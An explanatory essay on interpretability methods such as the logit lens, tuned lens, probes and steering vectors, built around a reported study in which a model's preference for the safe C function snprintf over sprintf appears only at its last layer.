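# When a security-relevant token appears only at a language model's last layer: computation or representation drift

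## How intermediate layers are read as token predictions

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step, the model uses a few dozen layers of computation to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. To find where in those layers a prediction forms, researchers often convert the internal state after each layer into token probabilities, as if the computation had stopped there. They can then plot any token's probability from the first layer to the last.

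When a model writes code, a single token can determine whether the program is safe. In C, for example, the function snprintf limits how many characters it writes into memory, while the older function sprintf does not. In some of these curves, the safe token's probability stays near zero through almost every layer and then jumps at the last. The last layer may compute the choice, or earlier layers may have already computed it and stored it in a form that the conversion to probabilities does not pick up.

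### From the residual stream to a probability

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and passes it through a stack of *L* layers, or blocks. A block has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, and the running total at a position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, treat this additive structure as the reason why transformers lend themselves to layer-by-layer analysis. With $h_\ell$ for the state after block $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ for everything that block adds,

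$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

(The attention part also takes in the states at earlier positions, which this notation leaves out.) Applying the rule repeatedly, from any layer up to the top, gives

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1}).$$

The final state is an earlier state plus all the later updates.

Two more steps turn the final state into a prediction. The final normalisation (LayerNorm or RMSNorm, depending on the model) rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row of *d* numbers for each vocabulary token, then multiplies the result and yields one score per token, the logit:

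$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L).$$

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results over the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one.

For a choice between two tokens the useful quantity is the margin, the logit of the safe token minus the logit of its unsafe rival:

$$m = z_{\text{safe}} - z_{\text{unsafe}} = (w_{\text{safe}} - w_{\text{unsafe}})\cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h_L),$$

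where each $w$ is that token's row of the unembedding matrix. The ratio of the two probabilities is $e^m$. A margin of 0 makes the tokens equally likely and a margin of 2 makes the safe one about 7.4 times as likely, whatever happens to the rest of the vocabulary. The formula has a consequence that matters a good deal later on. Any part of the normalised state at right angles to the difference $w_{\text{safe}} - w_{\text{unsafe}}$ contributes nothing to the margin, however much information about the choice it carries.

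### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the same two steps to an intermediate state:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the logit lens by setting the sum of later updates in the equation for $h_L$ to zero. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the resulting scores "pseudo-logits". They are what the model would predict if later layers added nothing to the residual stream. The method needs no training and only one extra matrix multiplication per layer.

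Just before the last block, only one term of the sum remains, $F_L(h_{L-1})$. Any gap between the lens reading at that point and the model's real output therefore comes from the last block's update and the change in normalisation it causes. So a jump at the last layer shows that this update raised the token, but not how. The block may have computed the choice from several facts, or it may have moved a choice already present in $h_{L-1}$ into the directions that the unembedding matrix reads. Its attention part may also have brought in the choice from another position in the text, which the lens would have missed because it reads only one position's vector at a time.

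Ordinary training doesn't require intermediate states to make sense under the final readout. The method works partly because each block adds to a shared total, and whatever an early block adds stays there unless a later block cancels it. Belrose and colleagues also measured how the updates relate to the prediction error in Pythia 6.9B, a model from an openly released research family. In every layer, at least 95% of the updates pointed in a direction that reduces the error. The alignment was weak (the cosine between update and gradient never exceeded 0.05 in size) but far stronger than that of random vectors. When they removed the model's 32 layers one at a time, only the first proved crucial, and removing any other barely worsened average predictions. This is consistent with the blocks gradually refining a guess. However, these results are averages over ordinary text, and the last block can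 still determine a particular token even if removing it has little effect on average.

### Drawing a curve for one token

A token's curve plots its probability against the layer number. To draw it, a researcher chooses a prompt and a position in it, records the residual stream at that position after every block, and applies the logit lens to each recorded state to get the token's probability of coming next. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of prompts that tell a model to avoid a certain word, uses this method on a model with 28 layers. The distribution computed at the last layer must equal the model's actual output, and the study checks this for every prompt. If the word spans several tokens, the study tracks the first one.

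In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the curves for the forbidden word's probability stay together near zero in layers 0 to 21 and separate only in the last six. When the model is told to avoid the word, the word's probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls in runs where the model obeys, but keeps rising in runs where it fails. The flat stretch shows only that the final readout, applied at those layers, gives the token almost no probability. This is not enough to support the paper's description of the stretch as one in which the model has not yet "decided" on any token.

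Softmax makes a token's probability curve look more abrupt than its logit curve. Suppose a token's logit starts 12 units below the log-sum-exp of all other tokens' logits and gains 3 units on it per layer, ending 3 units above. The token's probability at successive layers is then 0.000006, 0.0001, 0.002, 0.05, 0.5, and 0.95. On a plot, the probability looks flat and then jumps, although the logit gained the same amount at each layer.

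One remedy is to plot each token's rank in the vocabulary, because a move from 50,000th place to 50th is obvious in ranks but invisible in probabilities. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tracked the ranks of words such as "emergency" and "ambulance" through the 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model, on 144 cases that contained a hazard, of which the model had caught 65 and missed 79. Another remedy is to plot the margin between two candidate tokens. This suits a two-way choice better, because the margin can turn in favour of the safe token while both candidates are still far too improbable to show up on a plot of probabilities.

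The tracked token need not be the model's final output. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) used a step-by-step polynomial evaluation task and measured the lens probability of the correct intermediate value at internal positions. Results for a whole passage are usually shown in a grid with one cell for each layer at each token position. Each cell contains the most probable token and is coloured by probability, rank or entropy.

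Researchers mean different things when they say that a token "appears" at a layer. They may mean that it enters the top few candidates, or that its probability crosses some threshold. Belrose and colleagues use a stricter measure, "prediction depth", which counts the layers a model needs before its top candidate stops changing. The choice of criterion can change the answer by many layers. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model has to continue a repeated sequence, and the right token enters the top 20 at layer 6 but ranks first only at the final layer. A report that a token appears at the last layer is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the criterion, and easier to trust if the token's rank and margin also stay flat before that layer.

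A high reading also does not prove that the model relies on the token. *PatchLens* (2026), a plain-language account of these methods, notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model depends on may never appear as a top-ranked token. Oliver's Notes' *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, a short explainer, warns against treating the curve as a timeline of thought. The curve shows the depth at which one fixed linear readout can first decode a prediction.

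### Where the method came from and where it failed

The logit lens dates from 2020, when the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied it to GPT-2, OpenAI's model of the previous year. The decoded distributions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. A year later the same writer found that the method extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, a family of open models of similar design. nostalgebraist then tried an extension that keeps the last block in the readout:

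$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)\big).$$

In this extension, the last block runs directly on an earlier state, skipping the blocks between. This should have fixed the readings if the last block only translated states and the earlier states were already in the form it needs. Belrose and colleagues report that it only partly worked. On their example text, GPT-Neo-2.7B gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 even with the extension.

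They found that for BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the input token itself, which is rarely a plausible continuation. They also found that, averaged over a large body of text, the lens gives some tokens systematically more probability than the final layer does, and others less. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, they measured this bias at 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, in most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits. A bias this large matters when tracking any single token across layers. A function name might have near-zero probability in the middle layers simply because the lens underrates it in every context.

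These models are all old now, but newer ones have the same problem. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) applied the logit lens to the 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. The lens revealed almost nothing about the eventual token until the final phase of the computation, which averaged about a fifth of the depth across the study's eight models. A lens with a trained correction for each layer detected the token much earlier. A late jump under the plain logit lens is thus common in recent models and, on its own, is weak evidence that the prediction was determined late.

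### Representation drift

Belrose and colleagues attribute much of this failure to representation drift, in which the network may encode the same feature differently at different layers. The unembedding matrix fits the final layer's encoding, but an earlier state may hold the same information along other directions. The architecture allows this because no operation in the residual stream singles out particular axes. Barez and colleagues note that features there can lie along arbitrary directions.

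Their first evidence for drift comes from covariance matrices. For each layer, such a matrix records how every pair of the state's *d* coordinates varies together over many tokens. To compare layers with matrices $A$ and $B$, Belrose and colleagues computed

$$\frac{\langle A,B\rangle_F}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F},$$

which multiplies the matrices entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the sizes of both, so that a mere change of scale between layers has no effect. In Pythia 12B two coordinates with extremely high variance enter at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. With those two removed, similarity falls smoothly as the number of layers between the two states grows. At the final layer the covariance often changes sharply, and this is the observation that bears most directly on tokens that appear there.

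A sharp change in the covariance of hidden states at the last block is only limited evidence of whether a token's late appearance reflects computation or representation drift. If the block applied the same rotation to every state, it would lose no information and select no token, yet the covariance would change sharply and a logit lens applied one layer earlier would fail. A block that did a great deal of new computation could change the covariance just as sharply. Because the covariance describes the whole population of states, it can't show which of these happened to a given token in a given prompt.

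Drift can also come from an offset. The logit lens sets the later updates to zero, which assumes that zero is a neutral value for them. If the later blocks tend to add nearly the same vector for every input, the intermediate states all lack that vector, and the final normalisation and unembedding matrix receive inputs unlike those they received in training. An affine map, which multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, can correct both a fixed offset and a fixed rotation. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds one such map before the logit lens at each layer, trained so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final output.

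### Probes, patching and steering vectors

Work on this question also often uses probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal states to detect a property, such as whether the code being written needs a bounds check. High accuracy means that the information can be extracted from those states, but as Barez and colleagues stress, the model's later layers may never use it.

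Patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an internal state. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces that state with the corresponding state from a run on another prompt, and observes how the output changes.

A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's internal states to shift its output in a chosen way. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026), which steers code models towards safer use of cryptographic functions, writes the change to a state $h$ as $h' = h + \alpha\sigma v$. The unit vector $v$ gives the direction of the change, $\sigma$ measures how widely the states at that layer spread around their mean, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push.

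## The reported case: a safe C function that appears at the last layer

*Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs*, an April 2026 preprint by Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues, examines why language models keep writing code with well-known vulnerabilities. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. According to the abstract, the models encode security-relevant information from the earliest layers, but it stays "computationally inert" until the final layer, where it competes with the need to produce code in the expected format. In one result reported from the preprint, the probability of the C function snprintf stays near zero until the last layer and then jumps.

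### What the missing length limit does

Both sprintf and snprintf fill in a text template and write the result into a buffer, a block of memory that the programmer has set aside. The calls differ in one argument:

```c
char greeting[16];

sprintf(greeting, "Hello, %s", name);
snprintf(greeting, sizeof greeting, "Hello, %s", name);
```

The buffer holds 16 bytes. The greeting takes up seven, and the zero byte that ends every C string takes up one, which leaves room for a name of eight characters. sprintf receives the buffer's address but not its size, so it writes until the text is complete. Given a name of 20 characters, it writes 28 bytes, and the last 12 overwrite whatever memory comes next, which is called a buffer overflow. That memory may contain other variables, or the address to which the program returns when the current function ends. By overwriting the return address, an attacker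 who controls the name may be able to make the program jump to code they choose. snprintf takes the buffer's size as an extra argument, writes at most 15 characters and the zero byte, and discards the rest.

sprintf is not always dangerous. A programmer can safely use it to print one integer into a buffer of 64 bytes, and snprintf gives no protection if the programmer passes it the wrong size. Which function a model ought to write therefore depends on how large the buffer is and how long the input can get, and the model has to gather both facts from earlier in the code. The choice then comes down to a single name, which makes the pair convenient for a layer-by-layer study.

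### Models that recognise the flaws they write

The preprint starts from a difference in behaviour that it calls the Format-Reliability Gap. *The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026), a blog post about the work, explains that a model may produce a buffer overflow when asked for code, then name the bug, explain the danger and write the fix when asked whether that code has a vulnerability. Sandoval infers that training on more secure code addresses the wrong problem, because the model has already learned what a vulnerability is.

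A second research group has found a similar gap. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave seven commercial and open models 500 programming tasks each and checked the 3,500 resulting programs with an analysis tool from their own company, Cobalt AI. The tool flagged 55.8% of the programs as vulnerable, and for 1,055 of them it also produced a mathematical proof with a concrete input that triggers the fault. They then took 89 programs with proven flaws from an earlier test of five models on 50 tasks and asked each model to review its own code for vulnerabilities. The models caught 70 of the 89, or 78.7%.

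The two percentages that the paper's abstract puts side by side aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of tasks. On the smaller set, the models wrote vulnerable code 64.8% of the time. The models reviewing the code also saw only vulnerable programs, so a model that called every program unsafe would have scored 100%. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its own. Without safe programs in the test, we can't tell how much of the 78.7% reflects recognition and how much reflects a tendency to find fault when asked to.

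Another of Blain and Noiseux's experiments is better evidence for the gap. When they added explicit instructions to follow security best practices, the vulnerability rate on the smaller set fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and the rate for memory allocation hardly changed. The gap evidently doesn't arise only because review requests mention security and coding requests don't.

None of this shows where in the network the failure occurs. Blain and Noiseux queried the models without examining their internals, and they propose a different cause from Sandoval's, which is that most C code on the internet lacks the necessary checks and the models have learned to omit them. A model reviewing code can also use the whole function, while a model writing code must choose the function name before the rest of the line exists. A gap between the two tasks could arise in many places, or in many layers at once.

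### The path from the first layer to the last

To find the cause, Sandoval and colleagues followed the security-relevant information through the network. In Sandoval's account, the model registers the risky pattern in its early layers, but the signal has no effect through the middle of the network, and at the final layer the pressure towards fluent, correctly formatted output outweighs it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool* (Sandoval, 2026), a second post written four days later, repeats this account and adds that a model needs training if it never learned about a vulnerability, but may need only a small correction at the right layer if it has learned about it and doesn't act on it.

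The abstract and the posts contain no layer-by-layer measurements. The figures here come from a machine-generated summary of the preprint and may contain errors. According to the summary, a probe separated secure from insecure contexts with 100% accuracy at layer 0, but the probability of snprintf stayed near zero until it jumped 250-fold at layer 31. The curve reportedly had the same shape under a tuned lens. The models also reportedly produced secure code only 6.7% of the time, although they recognised the vulnerability in review 90% of the time.

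If these figures are right, they fit the authors' account well, and that account is a reasonable first interpretation. The probe result would show that the models distinguish the contexts from the start, although a perfect score that early may reflect only different words in the two sets of prompts. The flat curve is what one would expect if that information had no effect yet. The tuned lens is meant to correct for representation drift, so a jump that still appears with it seems less likely to be a failure of the readout.

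Neither the abstract nor Sandoval's posts give several details that would affect how much we can conclude from the curve. The first is what "layer 31" refers to. In a model with 32 blocks, it is the output of the last block if the blocks are numbered from zero. If layer 0 is instead the input to the first block, layer 31 is the state just before the last block, and the jump happened one block earlier than the last-layer account requires.

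If the tuned lens was trained mostly on ordinary prose, its training data may have contained few C function names. It could then miss an early preference for snprintf for the same reason as the plain logit lens, and the agreement between the two curves would be weak evidence against such a preference.

The prompts matter just as much. The curve may come from one prompt or from an average over many, and the model may have gone on to write snprintf in all, some or none of them. If snprintf already occurred earlier in the code, the last block might have copied it. If the request asked for secure code, the curve comes from a different situation than the one in which models usually fail.

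### Repair at a single layer

Sandoval and colleagues located the failure at one layer and intervened there, using a separate steering vector for each type of vulnerability. Sandoval describes the vector as restoring the security signal where other influences were crowding it out. Insecure generation fell by up to 74%, with almost no extra computation and no retraining, and general code quality held. The 74% figure is the best result among the cases tested, and the abstract doesn't give the average or the worst.

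The second-hand account also mentions patching at the same layer. Replacing the last block's entire output is uninformative by itself, because the final readout uses only that output to produce the prediction.

*Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs* reports that both the mechanism and the repair generalise across five models, three architecture families (apparently Llama, Mistral and Qwen) and six types of vulnerability. The abstract doesn't show results for each model, so it is unclear whether the jump was equally sharp in all of them or whether steering worked much better in some than in others. Sandoval is more cautious in his posts. Two months after the preprint, he still wanted to know whether the single-layer account holds across architectures and scales, whether several vectors would interfere with one another when a program carries several risks, and how well steering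 would work against inputs designed to evade it. In the second post he adds that localisation can be partial, and that other unsafe behaviours may not be as cleanly confined to one layer.

A study of one of these model families found more variation in which layer best separates safe from vulnerable code. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs, sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and covering five types of vulnerability. Their probes told safe from vulnerable code with 71% to 87% accuracy at the best layer for each type. Of the model's 32 layers, the best was between 9 and 11 for four types and the last for the fifth, code that fails to check a server's security certificate properly.

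The attention part of each block consists of 32 units, called heads, that work in parallel. To find which heads influence the choice, Yan and Yao then set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much the model's preference for the safe program over the vulnerable one changed. The heads that mattered were spread over many layers, and a head's importance had almost no relation to how well a probe could read security from it (the rank correlation was at most 0.072 in absolute value).

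Steering at the influential heads also worked. For unsafe deserialisation, in which a program may run an attacker's code while rebuilding data from an untrusted source, the share of programs with a detected flaw fell from 64.7% to zero, and 94.1% of the programs worked correctly. That result required a second steering vector for correctness. With a safety vector alone, security improved greatly but fewer programs worked, a loss that Sandoval does not report.

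This doesn't refute the single-layer account. Yan and Yao studied Python, where the choice between sprintf and snprintf doesn't arise, and they scored whole programs, so a sharp last-layer effect on one function name could disappear in the average. They also tested only the 256 heads with the highest probe accuracy, a quarter of the total, and didn't apply the same test to the feed-forward parts. But their results do show that a repair at one place can succeed even when many other places also influence the output.

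### A safe token that rises and a signal that loses

According to Sandoval, the final layer suppresses the security signal. But in the reported curve, the safe token, snprintf, rises by a factor of 250 at that layer. These results seem to conflict, because suppressing the security signal should lower snprintf.

The paper's own framework can explain both the jump and the loss. If the security information has no effect until the final layer, the jump may be that effect, and snprintf may lose because the effect is usually too small, so that it gains a great deal but still comes second.

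The probability of snprintf can rise at the last layer even while sprintf's lead over it grows. In a made-up example, snprintf has a probability of 0.0001 and sprintf 0.0002 just before the last block, and afterwards they have 0.025 and 0.9. The probability of snprintf has risen 250-fold, but its log-probability margin over sprintf has fallen from −0.7 to −3.6, so the unsafe choice has become far more likely relative to the safe one. Determining whether the last layer helps or harms security therefore requires the curves for both functions.

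The curve and the account may also describe different runs. Sandoval's posts explain failures, in which the model writes insecure code, but the snprintf curve could come from a success. It would then show how the model comes to choose the safe token, and one would need the matching curve from a failure to conclude anything about why models usually fail.

Alternatively, the "signal" may be what a probe detects rather than the token's score, and it can fade while the probability of snprintf rises. *DeepGuard* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to write safer code, is motivated by the concern that cues separating vulnerable from safe code may become harder to detect near the output, where the model's states are specialised for predicting the next token. This loss is not necessarily a problem, because once a model has settled on snprintf, the last layer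 no longer needs to represent the reasons.

Sandoval's explanation also relies on the word "format", which doesn't obviously favour either function. Both calls are valid, well-formatted C. sprintf takes one fewer argument and may be more common in the models' training code, but a preference for those reasons would be closer to the habit that Blain and Noiseux describe than to a demand for correct formatting. To show that format is responsible, researchers would have to vary the required format while keeping the programming task the same, and check whether the last block's contribution to the margin changes.

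## What each explanation claims, and what each predicts

In Sandoval's account, the pressure to write well-formatted code outweighs the security signal at the last layer. The competing view is that earlier layers had already determined the function name and the last layer only converted it into a readable form. Neither view defines what it means for a layer to "make" the choice. If it means that the choice depends on something that first exists at that layer, then a model's last layer never makes the choice.

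### Why the last block cannot create information

Once training ends, a block is a fixed function. The last block takes in the states at the current position and all earlier ones, and the same states always give the same output. (Any randomness comes afterwards, when software picks a token from the probabilities.) Suppose two prompts end with different margins. The states entering the last block must then differ as well, because identical states would have given identical margins. Whatever separates a prompt that leads to snprintf from one that leads to sprintf therefore exists before the last block runs. Information theory has a general version of this, the data-processing inequality. With $X$ for the prompt, $H_{L-1}$ for all the states entering the last block and $m$ for the final margin,

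$$I(X; m) \le I(X; H_{L-1}),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, two different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token position. The proof assumes smooth components, initial weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps. Under those conditions, the weights that would give two prompts the same state form a set of measure zero, like a curve on a plane, and training doesn't move a model onto it. The guarantee doesn't cover models deliberately built to break it, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding, or models whose numbers are coarsely rounded (quantised). In billions of comparisons on six models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts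 with the same last-token state, and in the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 models they tested, the states stayed distinct at every layer.

So the state at a single position almost surely identifies the whole prompt and everything that follows from it, including the choice of function and irrelevant details such as whether the number of semicolons is odd. The choice is therefore "present" before the last block only in a weak sense. The theorem shows only that different prompts almost surely produce different states, and later layers may be unable to use the difference.

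"Real computation" must then be a claim about the kind of function the last block applies, which we can assess by asking how simple a function could have read the choice one layer earlier. The usual standard of simplicity is an affine map, partly because the model's own readout is little more than a matrix multiplication. This standard is a convention, and more choices would count as "already there" with a more flexible readout.

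### Four things the last block could be doing

Write $\Delta$ for the amount that the last block adds to the margin. In re-encoding, the choice already lies along some direction $u$ that the unembedding matrix doesn't read, and the block copies it into the direction that the matrix does read:

$$\Delta = \alpha + u \cdot h_{L-1}.$$

The number $\alpha$ and the vector $u$ are the same for every prompt, so anyone who knew them could calculate the final margin one layer early. By this definition, a block that adds up several facts with fixed weights also counts as re-encoding.

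In combination, the effect of one fact depends on another. For example, `snprintf` matters most when the buffer is small and the input can be long. If earlier layers record these two facts separately, the last block has to combine them. Evidence of long input should then raise the margin a lot when the buffer is small and hardly at all when it is enormous.

Transport involves an earlier position in the text. In the greeting program from the previous section, the number 16 appears in the buffer declaration, well before the function name. The model may store the relevant fact, or even the finished choice, at that earlier position until the last block's attention moves it to the function name. By the theorem above, the state at the function name almost surely differs between the two cases even before this move, so transport is also a claim about where the information is in usable form.

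The last possibility is that the block changes the scale of the logits or lowers the logit of a rival token. Because of the final normalisation, the length of a state has no direct effect on the prediction. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, found a similar division in the late layers of three models. The angles between states tracked how similar their predictions were, while the lengths carried details of the context that did not determine the prediction. The scale of the logits depends on the share of the state that lies along directions the unembedding matrix reads. If the last block cancels a large component that the matrix barely reads, the normalisation scales up what remains, and all the logits grow by about the same factor.

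With RMSNorm, rescaling alone can't change which of two tokens ranks higher, because multiplying the difference between their logits by a positive number keeps its sign. But it can sharply raise the top token's probability. Suppose snprintf already ranks first, with a logit 5 units above each of 50,000 other tokens. Its probability is only 0.003 because there are so many other tokens. If the last block triples every logit, the lead becomes 15 units and the probability rises to 0.985.

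Suppression can produce a similar jump. If the block lowers sprintf's logit by 9 and leaves snprintf's unchanged, snprintf's margin over sprintf goes from −6 to +3. snprintf's probability then rises sharply, even though the block added nothing to its logit.

These possibilities can occur together. Transport concerns where the block's input comes from, suppression concerns which logit changes, and re-encoding and combination describe the function in between. Attention might bring in a finished choice, or it might bring in a single fact that the feed-forward part then combines with another. The list is also incomplete. For example, a block might turn a graded danger score into a sharp yes or no, which is not re-encoding, because an affine map cannot do it, and not combination, because it uses only one fact.

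Sandoval's account, that format "competes" with security and wins, fits more than one of these descriptions. Suppose security always adds 4 to the margin and format always subtracts 6. The effects add up, and format outweighs security by raising the rival's score. Suppose instead that security adds 4 when the format is free and nothing when it is strict. This is a combination, because the strict format switches the security signal off. The two cases would need different repairs. A strong enough security signal would outweigh format in the first case, but in the second it might have no effect until something stopped the format requirement from switching it off.

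### Why a two-way question is too coarse

Even if the last layer only re-encodes a choice made earlier, the network has to learn that step, and the choice can't reach the output without it. So showing that the last layer is necessary, or that intervening there changes the generated code, doesn't settle whether the layer computes the choice or re-encodes it.

A choice may also be partly formed before the last block, a possibility the question leaves out. A typical prediction seems to start as one of several candidates and gradually pull ahead. Lombardo and colleagues measured how often a lens with a trained correction ranked the model's eventual token first. It did so at roughly 20% to 33% of positions at the first layer (the paper gives different figures in different places) and at about 56% in the long middle phase, where the plain logit lens did so at only 3% to 10%. In early layers, the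 eventual token was also about twice as likely to be among the top five candidates as to be first, and this ratio fell steadily with depth.

These averages are over ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to guess, so they don't show how early a model settles on snprintf. At more than four positions in ten, the trained lens didn't yet rank the eventual token first during the middle phase. For those tokens, the later layers either changed the leading candidate or made it readable in a way an affine map couldn't. For snprintf, we might realistically find that most of the margin is predictable one block early and that the last block supplies the rest by combining facts.

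### Two small models with the same curve

Two simple, made-up models show why the logit lens cannot distinguish re-encoding from combination. Each chooses only between snprintf and sprintf and has no final normalisation. In both, the margin before the last block is −6 on every prompt.

Model D has already decided. It holds the choice in a separate coordinate $c$, which the unembedding matrix doesn't read and which is +3 on prompts that lead to snprintf and −3 on the others. The last block adds $6 + c$ to the margin, so the final margin is

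$$-6 + (6 + c) = c.$$

Model C holds two facts, $a$ and $b$, each either +1 or −1. We can take $a = +1$ to mean that the buffer is small and $b = +1$ to mean that the input can be long. The last block makes the margin +3 if both facts are +1, and −3 otherwise. To do this it adds

$$4.5 + 1.5a + 1.5b + 1.5ab.$$

The product $ab$ makes this a combination. Changing $a$ from −1 to +1 raises the margin by 6 when $b$ is +1 and doesn't change it when $b$ is −1.

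With only two tokens, the probability of snprintf is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. On a prompt that leads to snprintf, this probability rises from 0.0025 to 0.95 in both models. If both models receive the same prompts, with $c = +3$ exactly when both facts are +1, their logit lens curves are identical on every prompt, so collecting more curves can't distinguish the models.

A variant of model C makes the margin +3 if exactly one fact is +1, for which the last block adds $6 - 3ab$. The final margins are:

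| Fact $a$ | Fact $b$ | Margin before the last block | Model D | Model C | Exactly-one variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −6 | +3 | +3 | −3 |
| +1 | −1 | −6 | −3 | −3 | +3 |
| −1 | +1 | −6 | −3 | −3 | +3 |
| −1 | −1 | −6 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The variant is useful because, in model C, each fact alone makes snprintf more likely, and the sum $a + b - 1$ has the right sign in all four rows. In the variant, knowing one fact leaves the odds even (if all four rows are equally common), and no weighted sum of the two facts has the right sign in every row. An affine map can therefore recover the final margin exactly in model D, partly in model C and not at all in the variant.

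In these models too, snprintf can become much more likely without becoming the top prediction. When the prompt leads to sprintf, the probability of snprintf rises 19-fold, from 0.0025 to 0.047. Part of this rise comes from a constant that the last block adds on every prompt, 6 units in model D and 4.5 in model C.

The shape of the last updates doesn't distinguish the two small models either. Lombardo and colleagues found that in the final phase the updates grow up to tenfold and, in seven of eight models, concentrate on fewer directions. They interpret this as the network writing the winning token into a form that the unembedding matrix reads. That is plausible, but in both small models the last block writes along only one direction, the margin. Measuring where the update goes therefore doesn't show how the block calculates it, which is the point in dispute.

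Calendar arithmetic is a real task that resembles the exactly-one variant. Haim and McNamee gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B all 144 combinations of a starting month and an interval of one to twelve months, and recorded each model's predicted month. The starting month alone gives no information about the right answer, since all twelve answers are equally common for each starting month. They then tried to shift the prediction with steering vectors. Vectors that changed the starting month at its own position worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. Vectors that represented a different predicted month, added at the last position, worked mainly in the last third. The models thus seem to have combined the starting month and the interval well before the last block, so a choice that requires combining facts does not have to be made there.

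### Late conversion into words: the case of translation

The best-studied example of late conversion into output vocabulary comes from translation. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English, passes through English when it works in other languages. One task showed the model four foreign words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word to translate. The researchers used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so they could follow both tokens with the logit lens.

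Neither token had noticeable probability in roughly the first half of the layers. The English token's probability then rose sharply and fell, and the Chinese token's probability rose sharply in the last five layers. The pattern was the same in all three sizes of Llama-2 and on a fill-in-the-blank task.

Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers hold a concept that happens to lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, and that the last layers turn it into a word. They didn't conclude that the model picks an English word and translates it at the last moment, because most of each intermediate state lay along directions that contribute little to any token's logit, and the logit lens can't detect those directions. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, a measure of how strongly the state aligned with token directions stayed near 20% until about layer 70, then rose to 30%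 just as Chinese overtook English.

The final word depends on both the concept and the output language, even though the process sounds like re-encoding. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 handles the two separately. They ran one prompt that asked for "book" in Italian and another that asked for "lemon" in Chinese, then copied the last position's state from the first run into the second. When they copied it at layers 0 to 11, the model still produced the Chinese for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16 it produced the Italian for "lemon", and from about layer 16 onwards the Italian for "book". The model therefore determined the output language at an earlier layer than the concept.

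It is still unclear whether the last layers then combine the concept and the language, in the sense used here. If each word's unembedding row were roughly a concept vector plus a language vector, a state containing the right concept and language would score highest on the right word by simple addition. Otherwise, the late layers have to do something like model C. The copying results are consistent with both possibilities.

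The same experiments come closest to measuring transport. Before layer 16, the concept was available at the position of the word to be translated. It then reached the last position over layers 16 to 20 of the model's 32, so attention had moved it there about eleven layers before the end. This makes transport in the last block seem less likely for snprintf, although one word-translation task can't rule it out for code.

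Llama-2 is several generations old, but later studies found similar patterns in other models. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) reports that in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences, words that carry much of the meaning first appear in a form close to English. *OpenSeal* (2026) followed two 7-billion-parameter models through training. On a Chinese fill-in-the-blank task, successive checkpoints showed English dominating around layer 24 and Chinese increasingly taking over in deeper layers.

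Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, gave reason to doubt how much of the English phase is in the models rather than produced by the readout. They applied three readouts to the same hidden states. The plain logit lens assigned the most probability to English. The tuned lens and a statistical model of where each language's states lie in space both pointed to the languages of the task, though their estimates changed differently across the layers. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that the tuned lens partly collapses intermediate evidence towards the final language. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because they expected it to "optimize away" any English detour. Bayazit and colleagues could not say which readout is right, because there is no independent record of what language a hidden state is "in". They did not test programming languages.

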